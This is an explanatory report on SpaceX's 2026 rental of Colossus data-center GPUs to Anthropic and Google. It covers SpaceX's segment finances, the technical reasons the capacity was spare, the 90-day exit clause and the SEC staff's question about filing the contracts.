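# SpaceX's data-center rental revenue from Google and Anthropic and its 2026 share offering

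## SpaceX's business before the rentals (to April 2026)

SpaceX is an American company that launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite internet service and, since February 2026, develops artificial intelligence. In May and June 2026, weeks before it first sold shares to the public, it agreed to rent data-center computing capacity to two AI competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was to pay $1.25 billion a month, and Google $920 million a month. Together, the fees come to $2.17 billion a month, or an annual run rate (the monthly total times twelve) of about $26 billion, which is more than the $18.7 billion of revenue SpaceX reported for 2025. SpaceX had not earned the $26 billion when it signed, and the customers had not guaranteed it.

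Judging what the contracts were worth to SpaceX requires figures for its business without them, and most of those come from the filings for its share sale. Before offering shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the securities markets. Companies new to the market generally use Form S-1, whose main part is the prospectus, the document given to investors. SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May 2026, and Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) describes it as the public's first real look at the company's finances. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 1 June with the same segment results for 2025.

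### How xAI came into SpaceX

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and still runs it. He started xAI in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of large language models that people use through a chatbot, the social network X and other companies' software. Musk bought X, then called Twitter, in October 2022. xAI took over X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, acquiring the chatbot, the social network and a set of very large data centers.

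In both mergers, the owners of the acquired company were paid in shares of the acquirer. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the second merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk held a majority of the votes in both companies, so an outside buyer might have paid more or less than $250 billion for xAI. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported on the day of the merger that the combined company planned a public offering for later that year.

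SpaceX's main stated reason for the merger was to put AI data centers into orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Its own rockets would carry them up and Starlink would relay the data, and it expects to begin as early as 2028. The rentals to Anthropic and Google involve data centers on the ground in Tennessee and Mississippi, which xAI built to train Grok.

### Three segments and the 2025 accounts

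Since the merger, SpaceX has reported results in three segments. The Space segment sells launches and spacecraft missions to outside customers, including NASA and the US military. The Connectivity segment is mostly Starlink, which had 8.9 million subscribers at the end of 2025, about twice as many as a year earlier. The AI segment holds Grok, X and the data centers.

The table gives each segment's revenue and operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. A minus sign marks an operating loss.

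| Segment | Revenue in 2025 ($ million) | Operating income in 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 11,387 | 4,423 |
| Space | 4,086 | −657 |
| AI | 3,201 | −6,355 |
| **SpaceX in total** | **18,674** | **−2,589** |

Starlink was the business that made money. The Space segment reported a small loss, but its accounts leave out much of what it does. When a Falcon rocket carries Starlink satellites, SpaceX books no revenue for the launch and adds the launch cost to the value of the satellites. Of the 165 Falcon launches in 2025, 122 were internal and 43 were for customers. The segment also spent $3,004 million on research for Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is still testing. Without that spending, it would have made a substantial profit.

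In 2025, AI had an operating loss of $6,355 million. Space and Connectivity together had operating income of $3,766 million, so SpaceX as a whole had an operating loss of $2,589 million. In 2024, the company had made an operating profit of $466 million, with AI losing $1,561 million. The AI loss grew by about $4.8 billion while the company's overall result worsened by about $3.1 billion, so AI accounts for more than the entire decline. After interest and tax, SpaceX's net loss for 2025 was $4,937 million.

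The 2025 accounts include xAI, although SpaceX did not own it that year. American accounting rules treat a merger between companies under the same controlling owner as a reorganization, so the acquirer restates its past accounts as though the companies had always been one. SpaceX did this for every year it presented, including both xAI and X. The $18,674 million is therefore the revenue of a group that did not exist in that form until February 2026. Excluding the AI segment leaves about $15.5 billion for rockets and satellites. This figure is approximate because the restatement also cancels any sales the companies made to one another, but it is probably close to what people thought of as SpaceX's revenue before the merger.

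SpaceX's largest customer in 2025, which the prospectus identifies only as Customer A, supplied 20.9% of revenue and bought from all three segments. No other customer supplied as much as 10%.

### What the AI segment sold, and why it lost money

Advertising on X brought in $1,844 million in 2025, about 58% of the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. The other $1,357 million came from a category called "AI Solutions & Infrastructure". SpaceX's description of this category covers subscriptions to X and Grok, licenses to use X's data, and fees from software developers who connect their programs to Grok. Despite the word "Infrastructure", it does not include rent for computing capacity.

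The advertising business was also weak. Its revenue fell from $2,323 million in 2023 to $1,728 million in 2024, after advertisers left X, and recovered only a little in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was down $100 million from a year earlier, which SpaceX attributed to rebuilding its advertising system. Growth in subscription revenue more than offset that drop. The AI segment's total revenue for the quarter was $818 million, about two thirds of what Anthropic would soon agree to pay per month.

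The segment had revenue of $3,201 million and costs of $9,556 million in 2025. The largest cost was research and development at $5,064 million, more than four times the 2024 figure, and most of the increase came from computing. Much of the rest was overhead, and $487 million was restructuring, mainly settlements with former Twitter employees over the 2022 layoffs.

AI models are trained and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of those used for AI. When a company buys GPUs, it records the purchase as capital expenditure. Rather than counting the full price as a cost that year, it spreads the price over the GPUs' expected life and charges part of it each year as depreciation. SpaceX assumes its servers will last five to six years, so a GPU that went into service in 2025 will reduce the AI segment's results until about 2030,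 whether or not it is used. SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025, more than on rockets and satellites combined, so much depreciation was still to come.

Higher GPU depreciation added $1,673 million to the segment's research costs in 2025. Infrastructure and cloud computing, which includes capacity that xAI bought from other companies while it built its own data centers, added another $1,440 million.

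The AI segment lost money even before depreciation, an accounting charge for money already spent. SpaceX also publishes a measure that adds back $3,568 million of depreciation and amortization, $1,063 million of pay in the form of shares, and the restructuring costs. On that measure, the segment still lost $1,237 million. Rental income would be especially useful in this position, because the largest costs were already fixed and the existing products did not cover even the rest.

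### Colossus and Colossus II

Colossus, the first site, is on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus II is a group of data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. xAI built both sites to train Grok. Training a large model requires a cluster, which is a very large number of GPUs working on one task with fast connections between them.

SpaceX stresses construction speed more than any other feature. It had the first cluster of Colossus running in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91 days, against an industry benchmark it cites of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an empty site. The comparison somewhat overstates Colossus's advantage, since xAI put that cluster inside the shell of an existing factory. The 122 and 91 days also measure the time to a first working cluster, not a finished site. Even with a generous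 allowance for both points, the gap between three or four months and two years is large.

Getting electricity often delays such projects, because a utility may need years to connect a large new customer. xAI avoided this delay by generating most of its own power on site, using large batteries from Tesla, Musk's car company, to steady the supply. SpaceX expects a dedicated natural gas plant to become the main power source for Colossus II, with more power coming from the grid over time.

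SpaceX measures the size of its AI data centers by the power they draw, as is common in the industry. Its GPUs drew a combined 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and the same at the end of March 2025. Their draw rose to 0.8 gigawatts by the end of 2025 and about 1.0 gigawatt by 31 March 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX describes itself as the first company to deploy a gigawatt-scale coherent training cluster, meaning one whose chips can work together as a single system. The gigawatt is the combined total for Colossus and Colossus II.

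SpaceX calls this measure "nameplate compute draw" and calculates it by multiplying the number of installed GPUs by the rated power of each. The figure excludes cooling, lighting and wiring losses, so the sites need more than a gigawatt of supply at full load. More important for the rentals, it counts installed chips whether or not they are in use. It therefore shows how much capacity SpaceX had by the spring of 2026, but not how much of that capacity Grok was using.

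xAI did use the machines for Grok. It had released four major versions since November 2023, and in the spring of 2026 it was training the fifth at Colossus II. About 117 million people used Grok's features in March 2026, most of them presumably without paying. The separate Grok plans had only about 1.9 million subscribers, twice as many as three months earlier, though some of X's 4.4 million subscribers were no doubt paying partly for Grok. Even so, Grok had few paying users for a gigawatt of computing capacity.

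### Cursor, an early outside user

SpaceX promised capacity on its GPUs to another company before Anthropic. In April 2026 it agreed to supply computing capacity to Anysphere, a San Francisco company better known as Cursor, after its AI tool for writing software. The two companies also agreed to work together on improving existing models, including Grok, and possibly on developing new ones.

Cursor needed large amounts of computing power, which SpaceX had, to serve its users and improve its product. SpaceX wanted Cursor's data on what programmers ask for, how they revise the answers and how they structure their programs. Such data is useful for training models because running and checking a program gives a clear signal of whether the model got it right.

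Together with the computing agreement, SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor at a price that valued it at $60 billion, payable in SpaceX shares if the purchase closed after the public offering. If SpaceX ended the option agreement, or if Cursor ended it because of a serious breach by SpaceX, Cursor would receive a termination fee of $1.5 billion and a further $8.5 billion under the computing agreement. The total of $10 billion is more than three times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. SpaceX bought Cursor later in 2026.

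So the large sums in the prospectus's summary of the deal go from SpaceX to Cursor, whereas rent would go from Cursor to SpaceX. SpaceX also warned investors that the computing agreement might raise the AI segment's research and administrative costs. The deal is evidence that by April SpaceX was willing to let another company use its GPUs and believed it could spare some. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would pay a market price for them, because SpaceX wanted Cursor as a partner and possible acquisition, and the computing was part of its offer.

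## Anthropic rents Colossus (May 2026)

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus (which both companies call Colossus 1), the older of SpaceX's Memphis sites. Anthropic expected to gain more than 300 megawatts of capacity, or over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month. Neither its announcement nor SpaceX's notice of the same day, *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (SpaceXAI, 2026), gave a price or an end date. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which Musk said that day would no longer be a separate company.

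### The price and the larger deal

Outside analysts' estimates of the rent were far too low. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, estimated $5 billion to $6 billion by applying hourly rental rates to its own estimate of the chips at Colossus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

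Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, through May 2029. Anthropic would pay less in May and June 2026, while SpaceX ramped up capacity. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider.

The deal had also grown, and in the S-1 it covered capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, where SpaceX was training the next version of Grok. On the day of the filing, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown wrote that the company would add GB200s, a newer type of Nvidia chip, at Colossus II throughout June. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reproduces his post.

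SpaceX first disclosed the size of the larger deal in its amended filing of 1 June and repeated it in the final prospectus of 12 June. Anthropic was getting about 325,000 GPUs, roughly 105,000 more than it had announced, along with the ordinary processors, storage and networking needed to run them. Anthropic already had the whole of Colossus, so the additional chips were presumably at Colossus II.

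The added chips explain only part of the gap between the estimates and the price. Scaling Mirae's upper estimate by the number of GPUs gives about $9 billion a year, well short of the $15 billion price. The newer chips would rent for more than the older ones, which may explain some of the rest.

The headline contract value assumes that the contract runs to its last month, May 2029. From July 2026, Anthropic would make 35 monthly payments of $1.25 billion, or $43.75 billion. SpaceX did not disclose the reduced fee for May and June 2026, but even at the full price those two months would add only $2.5 billion, so the total is at most $46.25 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the same range in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives a figure within this range that is close to three years at the full fee.

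Anthropic had not committed to paying any of these totals, because either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, the two had agreed on larger terms.

### Why SpaceX had capacity to rent

SpaceX wrote in its S-1 of 20 May that the arrangement allowed it to "monetize unused compute capacity" while keeping the option of moving that capacity back to its own projects. It added that it had enough capacity for both Grok and Anthropic. In the 1 June amendment, SpaceX changed "unused compute capacity" to "a portion of the compute capacity". It gave no reason for the change, but the later wording is easier to defend because some of the rented chips were at a site SpaceX was using for its most important training run.

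Musk gave a more specific reason on 6 May. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes his post that he was willing to lease Colossus because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2". This does not explain why a company that wanted to train ever larger models no longer needed the more than 220,000 GPUs in Colossus for training.

Bloomberg published an explanation for the rental on 12 June, the date of the final prospectus. According to people who spoke to Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data center campuses working as one cluster. But Colossus was more than ten miles from the other two, and the connection was too slow. Aging network equipment made the delays worse. Colossus also had a mixture of chip generations, while the newer campuses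 were more uniform. SpaceX decided that Colossus would be worth more as a rental than as part of the cluster.

These problems matter because the GPUs in a cluster depend on one another during training. Each GPU processes its own share of the data, then they all exchange results and update the model before any of them can begin the next step. A large training run repeats this cycle many times, so a slow link delays every GPU. A signal takes about 80 microseconds to cross ten miles of optical fiber, far longer than it takes to cross a building, and old equipment adds to the delay.

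Mixed chips cause a similar problem. If a new GPU finishes its share in one second and an old one takes two, the new GPU sits idle for half of every step. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but that takes careful tuning. Mirae estimated that Colossus had about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, both from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and 20,000 GB200s from its successor, Blackwell. Tom's Hardware attributes the mixture to the speed of construction, as xAI installed whatever chips it could get. The 122-day build that SpaceX advertises may therefore have made the site less useful for training later.

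Ludlow's sources were anonymous, and SpaceX did not respond to his request for comment, but his account is consistent with the company's public statements. SpaceXAI listed all three chip types in its announcement, and Musk had confirmed that training had moved. Mirae's analysts had reached nearly the same conclusion about the chips a month earlier, though their counts were estimates.

If the report is right, it also weakens SpaceX's claim to investors that it was the first to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale cluster, because that gigawatt included both sites. Without Colossus, about 0.7 gigawatts would remain. SpaceX might have linked the sites for a time or for some kinds of work, but by May it had evidently stopped relying on the link for its largest models.

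Technical trouble only partly explains the rental. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, wrote that SpaceX rented out the site because it could not get the site to work for its own models, not because it had a surplus. But inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, needs much less coordination than training, because a small group of GPUs can handle each request without waiting for the rest of the site. If Grok had had many more users, SpaceX could have served them from Colossus, much as Anthropic planned to serve its own customers.

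In Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook said that Colossus had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". Chkaiban put Grok's annualized revenue at less than $1 billion and expected Anthropic's to exceed $40 billion. SpaceX probably stopped training at Colossus because of the technical problems, and it had no better use for the site because demand for Grok was weak.

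Commentators often cite a report by The Information that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential. Axios cautions that this could reflect low demand, inefficient use or both. Tom's Hardware compares the figure with 40% or more at Meta and Google, which suggests that xAI got little more than a quarter as much out of each chip as they did. The comparison also suggests that the figure measures useful work against the chips' theoretical maximum. Even a busy, well-run cluster falls far short of 100% on such a measure, so the 11% does not mean that 89% of the GPUs stood idle.

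None of this explains why SpaceX rented out the roughly 105,000 GPUs at Colossus II, which had newer and more uniform chips. Most likely, Anthropic offered more for them than SpaceX expected to gain by using them itself. SpaceX needed the money. Its AI segment had an operating loss of $2,469 million in the first quarter of 2026, and SpaceX spent another $7,723 million on AI capital expenditure that quarter. At the full fee, Anthropic would pay $3,750 million a quarter.

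Some observers took the deal as a sign that SpaceX was giving up on building leading models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called it "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", since a company trying to stay at the frontier would keep its capacity. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought this was a misconception because xAI was keeping the larger Colossus II. He added in June that Anthropic had booked capacity there too. SpaceX continued with Grok and released version 4.5 on 8 July. Mollick's argument still has some merit, because SpaceX cannot train Grok on the GPUs it rents out at Colossus II.

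### Why Anthropic wanted it

Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. On the day of the announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference in San Francisco that the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew 80-fold. "That is the reason we have had difficulties with compute," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*).

The 80-fold figure is an annual pace, despite the article's title. A business that triples every quarter grows about 80-fold in a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue did roughly triple, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in the spring. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, or a little under 80% a quarter. Demand at the end of March was therefore probably about two thirds higher than it had prepared for, a serious shortfall for a company that needs GPUs to answer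 every request.

Customers had noticed the shortage. Anthropic limited how much they could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period, and lowered the limits for some customers at busy times. Ji reports that Anthropic's main services had recently been available about 99.1% of the time, which amounts to almost 80 hours of downtime a year. Software bugs also led to some complaints. Anthropic acknowledged in late April that three bugs had been degrading Claude Code since early March.

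Together with the SpaceX deal, Anthropic announced three changes, all effective the same day:

- It doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for its paid plans.
- It ended the peak-hour reductions for subscribers to Pro and Max, its paid plans for individuals.
- It raised the limits for software developers who connect their own programs to its Opus models.

Anthropic attributed the new limits to its other recent computing deals as well as the one with SpaceX, and it introduced the limits before it had received all of the Colossus capacity. They are good evidence of what Anthropic wanted the capacity for, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from Colossus.

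Colossus appealed to Anthropic mainly because it was available quickly. Anthropic had already arranged for far more capacity elsewhere, but most of it would take much longer to arrive. An agreement with Amazon covered up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Another 5 gigawatts, from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, would begin to arrive in 2027. Colossus offered only about 0.3 gigawatts, but its buildings, chips and power supply were already in place, and Anthropic could have all of that capacity within weeks.

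The weaknesses of Colossus also mattered less to Anthropic, which planned to use the site to improve service for Pro and Max subscribers. That work is mostly inference, so Anthropic had little need to link Colossus to distant campuses or synchronize old and new chips. It already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs, as well as on chips from Amazon and Google. The site could therefore be worth a great deal to Anthropic even though SpaceX had found it awkward for training.

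Still, the rent of $15 billion a year equaled about half of Anthropic's annualized revenue when the two companies signed. Better service would also help Anthropic keep existing customers, so new ones would not have to cover the full amount, but the price makes sense only if Anthropic expected its rapid growth to continue.

### A deal between competitors

Musk had spent months attacking Anthropic. In September 2025 he dismissed the idea that Anthropic could ever win the AI race, according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion, he replied that its AI hated white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. In March he asked whether any company was more hypocritical than Anthropic.

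On 6 May he explained his change of mind in a post. He wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior members of Anthropic's team to understand how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and that he was impressed. Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026) reproduces the beginning of the post. He added, "No one set off my evil detector," and said he was then comfortable with the lease.

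SpaceX had strong commercial reasons to sign the deal regardless of what Musk thought of Anthropic, though the meetings may well have mattered to him. The company had filed a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 April and was about to publish it. Analysts who spoke to Roytburg thought the deal had much more to do with the coming share sale than with Musk's opinion of Anthropic, because it gave SpaceX a well-known AI customer to show investors.

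Others pointed to a shared rival, OpenAI. It is Anthropic's largest competitor, and Musk, who co-founded it, was suing it. Ben Pouladian, who researches technology markets, summed up the theory as "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner". Neither company gave this as a reason, and Anthropic's shortage of computing power and SpaceX's spare capacity are enough to explain the deal.

Anthropic said much less about the relationship. In its announcement, it listed SpaceX among several suppliers and did not mention Musk's attacks. It also "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit. That statement did not commit Anthropic to anything, but it was useful to SpaceX, which had given orbital data centers as its main reason for buying xAI and devoted much of its own announcement to them.

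Renting from a competitor carried risks for Anthropic. It kept ownership of its models and data under the contract, but SpaceX controlled the machines. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg could not establish whether the contract contained such a right, and SpaceX did not mention one in its S-1 summary of the agreements. In any case, SpaceX could end the contract on 90 days' notice without giving a reason.

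Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management saw an 80% chance that the deal would still exist in two years. His doubts were mostly about Musk's habit of changing his mind. Musk said that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing capacity became very scarce. On 10 July, after another X user suggested that Musk could kill Anthropic by cutting it off, Musk wrote that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic" and would never cut it off in a way that hurt it badly.

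## The exit clause and the regulator's question (late May to June 2026)

Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreements on 90 days' notice without paying a penalty. Anthropic presumably keeps the GPUs and pays for them until the 90 days are up, when the capacity returns to SpaceX. How much rent Anthropic had promised therefore depends on when it could first give notice. SpaceX changed its description of that date as the offering approached.

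### The changing wording

In the S-1 of 20 May, the exit clause was a single sentence allowing either party to terminate on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quoted it the same day. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have given notice as soon as it signed and owed about three months' rent, with a reduced fee for two of those months. Bloomberg mentioned the clause that evening but led with the deal's value, nearly $45 billion over three years.

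On 28 May, after an X user suggested that the agreement was for three years, Musk replied that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years", though he said it might turn out that way. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic From SpaceX's Data Center* also quotes him describing the terms as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. He also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX needed the capacity back, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*.

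Musk's post put the firm commitment at 180 days, twice the 90 that SpaceX's first wording in the S-1 allowed. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated the post as a retreat from a three-year contract, which it was only in comparison with the headlines.

SpaceX amended the S-1 on 1 June to say that either party could give notice only "after the initial three-month period". *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reported the change the next day. SpaceX kept the new wording in the final prospectus of 12 June and did not explain it. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk was probably describing the same clause, and SpaceX had probably left the initial period out of its first summary. Taken literally, though, his post means that neither party can give notice for 180 days and that the deal then runs for another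 90.

The table shows what each version implies if the three months started on 3 May, the signing date given in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. SpaceX did not say whether they ran from signing or from the first delivery of capacity, so the dates could be some weeks out.

| Date | Where the wording appears | First day for notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | S-1 | 3 May 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
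| 28 May | Musk's post, read word for word | 30 October 2026 | 28 January 2027 |
| 1 June | Amended S-1, repeated in the final prospectus | 3 August 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| 4 August | SpaceX's second-quarter report | After "a number of months" | Unclear |

By August SpaceX was describing its cloud services agreements as a group, without naming Anthropic, so the vaguer wording may just reflect having several customers. It could also cover a longer initial period. Cape Fear Advisors found a longer initial period in Anthropic's October filing. By then, the earliest possible date for giving notice had moved to January 2027.

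On 1 June Musk posted again, calling the arrangement a short-term deal that might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price. SpaceX's filings describe a contract that continues at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 unless someone ends it. These descriptions differ less in practice than they seem to, because the price was firm for only about six months. If market rents for GPUs fell, Anthropic could threaten to give notice unless SpaceX cut the fee, and if rents rose, SpaceX could make the same threat to raise it.

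Only SpaceX's side has said who wanted the short contract term. SpaceX had an interest in presenting the exit clause as its own idea, because a clause the customer insisted on might have suggested doubts about the service. Anthropic also had reason to want the clause, since it had about 10 gigawatts of capacity on order from other suppliers.

### The staff's comment and the filing rule

When a company registers shares for sale, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the registration statement and sends numbered comments. The company answers by letter and often revises the statement. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) counts four rounds of comments on SpaceX's offering. The first letter had 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a sample of 50 recent offerings that the accounting firm Deloitte examined. The SEC released the correspondence on 13 July,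 a month after the shares began trading, so people who bought in the offering could read the amended clause but not the argument SpaceX had based on it.

In its letter of 29 May, the staff noted that SpaceX had revised the S-1 in response to an earlier comment and that the revisions included Anthropic's monthly price, so the staff may have prompted SpaceX to publish it. SpaceX had published only a summary of the contract, and the staff then asked "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement", which would mean attaching the contract itself as a public exhibit.

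The staff cited Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a company's filings outside the financial statements. The SEC's *§ 229.601* (2023) contains the text. A company must file any material contract that it made outside the ordinary course of business and has yet to perform in full. A contract is material, broadly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it is of a type that "ordinarily accompanies" the company's kind of business, it counts as ordinary course, and the company may leave it unfiled unless it belongs to one of four categories:

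- contracts with insiders, such as directors, officers and underwriters, with an exception for some purchases and sales at market prices;
- contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent";
- purchases or sales of property, plant or equipment for more than 15% of the company's fixed assets;
- material leases under which the company holds property described in the filing.

The rule on leases does not cover the Anthropic deal, even though Musk called it a "lease," because the rule applies to property a company rents from someone else, and here SpaceX is the landlord. It was harder to judge whether the deal met the test of substantial dependence, for which the SEC sets no percentage. The closest of the SEC's examples is a continuing contract to sell "the major part" of a company's products or services.

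### SpaceX's reply

SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June, the day the company filed the amendment. They told the staff that the agreements were made in the ordinary course of business and that none of the four categories applied. According to Cape Fear Advisors, which quoted from the letter, SpaceX gave two reasons why its business did not substantially depend on the agreements. It said that if they ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It also said that dependence was inconsistent with either party's right to leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

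Whether the agreements were ordinary course is debatable. SpaceX had reported no revenue from renting out computing capacity in 2025, and when it signed with Anthropic, its only known comparable agreement was with Cursor, a partner it had an option to buy. But the test concerns the kind of business a company conducts, and the SEC does not require a long record in it. xAI had been running large data centers since 2024. SpaceX told investors in the amended S-1 that it expected to sign more contracts of this sort, and it signed one with Google four days later.

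SpaceX's position that the agreements were in the ordinary course of business was probably defensible, and the rest of its reply depended on it. If they had fallen outside the ordinary course, SpaceX would have had to file them because they were material, regardless of the exit clause or the demand for GPUs. A contract worth $15 billion a year was plainly material to a company with $18.7 billion of revenue.

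SpaceX had good evidence that it could find other customers. Anthropic urgently needed capacity and had agreed to pay far more than outside analysts expected. But 325,000 GPUs would be hard to place with new customers in 90 days, and only a few companies could take close to that many. Colossus's mix of chips would suit some of those companies badly. SpaceX could have used the GPUs for Grok, but that would have brought in no rent, and it had just moved its training out of Colossus.

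The argument also relied on a shortage that might not last as long as the contract. Anthropic would be most likely to leave once computing capacity became plentiful, and SpaceX would then need a new tenant in a weak market. In July, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD announced up to 2 gigawatts of new capacity, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors argued that Anthropic would fill capacity it owned or had already paid for before it used Colossus, and so would drop Colossus first. Whether it does depends on its demand in 2027. So far its demand has risen, and by October it had agreed to rent more from SpaceX.

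SpaceX's point about the free exit is harder to accept, because Anthropic's right to leave made the revenue less secure but did not reduce its importance to SpaceX. A factory that sells most of its output to one buyer depends on that buyer just as much if the buyer can leave at any time.

SpaceX's own right to leave is better evidence that it did not depend on the rent. A company that badly needed the money would be unlikely to bargain for the power to end the agreement, and SpaceX told the SEC staff that it had negotiated for a termination provision partly to keep this flexibility. Musk's post of 28 May supports that account. The text of the rule also supports SpaceX's position slightly, because the SEC's example is a "continuing" contract, and an agreement that either side can end at short notice is more like a series of short contracts. On the day of the reply, however, neither company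 could give notice under the clause for about another two months.

SpaceX might have made a stronger case by arguing that Anthropic's fee was too small a share of its revenue to require filing the agreements. If its other revenue stayed at the 2025 level, a full year of the fee would make up about 45% of the total, which is less than "the major part" if that phrase means more than half. SpaceX had also not yet received a month's rent at the full rate, and Starlink was earning billions of dollars in operating income without Anthropic. For these reasons, SpaceX was probably entitled to leave the agreements unfiled in June.

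That conclusion may not hold for the whole contract. PwC's *Section 102. Item 1.01 Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement* reproduces SEC staff guidance on agreements that become material later. A company must apply the same Item 601 tests and file such an agreement with its report for the period in which it becomes material. In the third quarter of 2026 one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied about a third of SpaceX's revenue.

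### The same contracts in the prospectus

While SpaceX was telling the staff how little it would lose if the agreements ended, it featured them prominently in the offering. The amended S-1 described them in the summary near the front of the prospectus, including the monthly fee payable through May 2029. SpaceX wrote that the opportunity positioned it as "a differentiated provider of high-performance compute capacity". It also called the combination of rentals and its own AI products a "dual monetization strategy" that would help it earn a return on its investment.

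Cape Fear Advisors objected that SpaceX could not use the contracts' importance to sell an offering while treating them as ordinary enough to change quietly. This objection overstates the filing rule, because materiality and substantial dependence are separate tests, and the SEC allows companies to leave many important contracts unfiled. A company can also be pleased with a large customer while believing it could replace that customer.

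Even so, the two descriptions lead to very different valuations. An investor who accepted what SpaceX told the staff would count on about six months of rent, worth less than $7.5 billion, and then on whatever the market would pay for the GPUs. That later income could still be large if computing stayed scarce, but a fee "through May 2029" sounds like income that SpaceX had already secured. SpaceX disclosed the exit in the same paragraph as the fee, but investors had to work out for themselves how much it mattered.

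SpaceX did not file the agreements, and its shares began trading on 12 June. The SEC staff evidently did not insist on filing, but that is only weak evidence that they found SpaceX's reply convincing. The SEC does not approve offerings or vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and SpaceX had to state this on the cover of its prospectus.

### Terms that investors could not see

SpaceX's summary of the agreements left out the reduced fee for May and June. It also did not mention any service guarantees, such as the share of the time that the GPUs had to be working, or any remedies if SpaceX fell short. Cloud providers commonly credit customers' bills for downtime. If Anthropic had a right to such credits, SpaceX could earn less than $1.25 billion in a month with too much downtime, without either company giving notice.

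SpaceX wrote of "agreements" in the plural but did not explain how they divided the GPUs or the fee. Investors could not tell whether a party could end one agreement and keep another. This matters because Anthropic might want to hand back the older chips at Colossus and keep the newer ones at Colossus II.

The agreements might have shown which costs SpaceX had agreed to pay, such as electricity, repairs and replacing failed chips. Readers could then have used the published accounts to make at least a rough estimate of SpaceX's profit margin. The agreements would not have shown the margin directly, since a contract with a customer rarely lists the supplier's costs.

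SpaceX was about to sign with Google and may have wanted to keep Anthropic's terms from it. The SEC lets companies redact terms they normally keep confidential, as long as the omitted information is not material. SpaceX could perhaps have redacted the price of each type of chip and still published the full termination clause, which would have shown investors when the initial period began and what each side owed the other after either gave notice.

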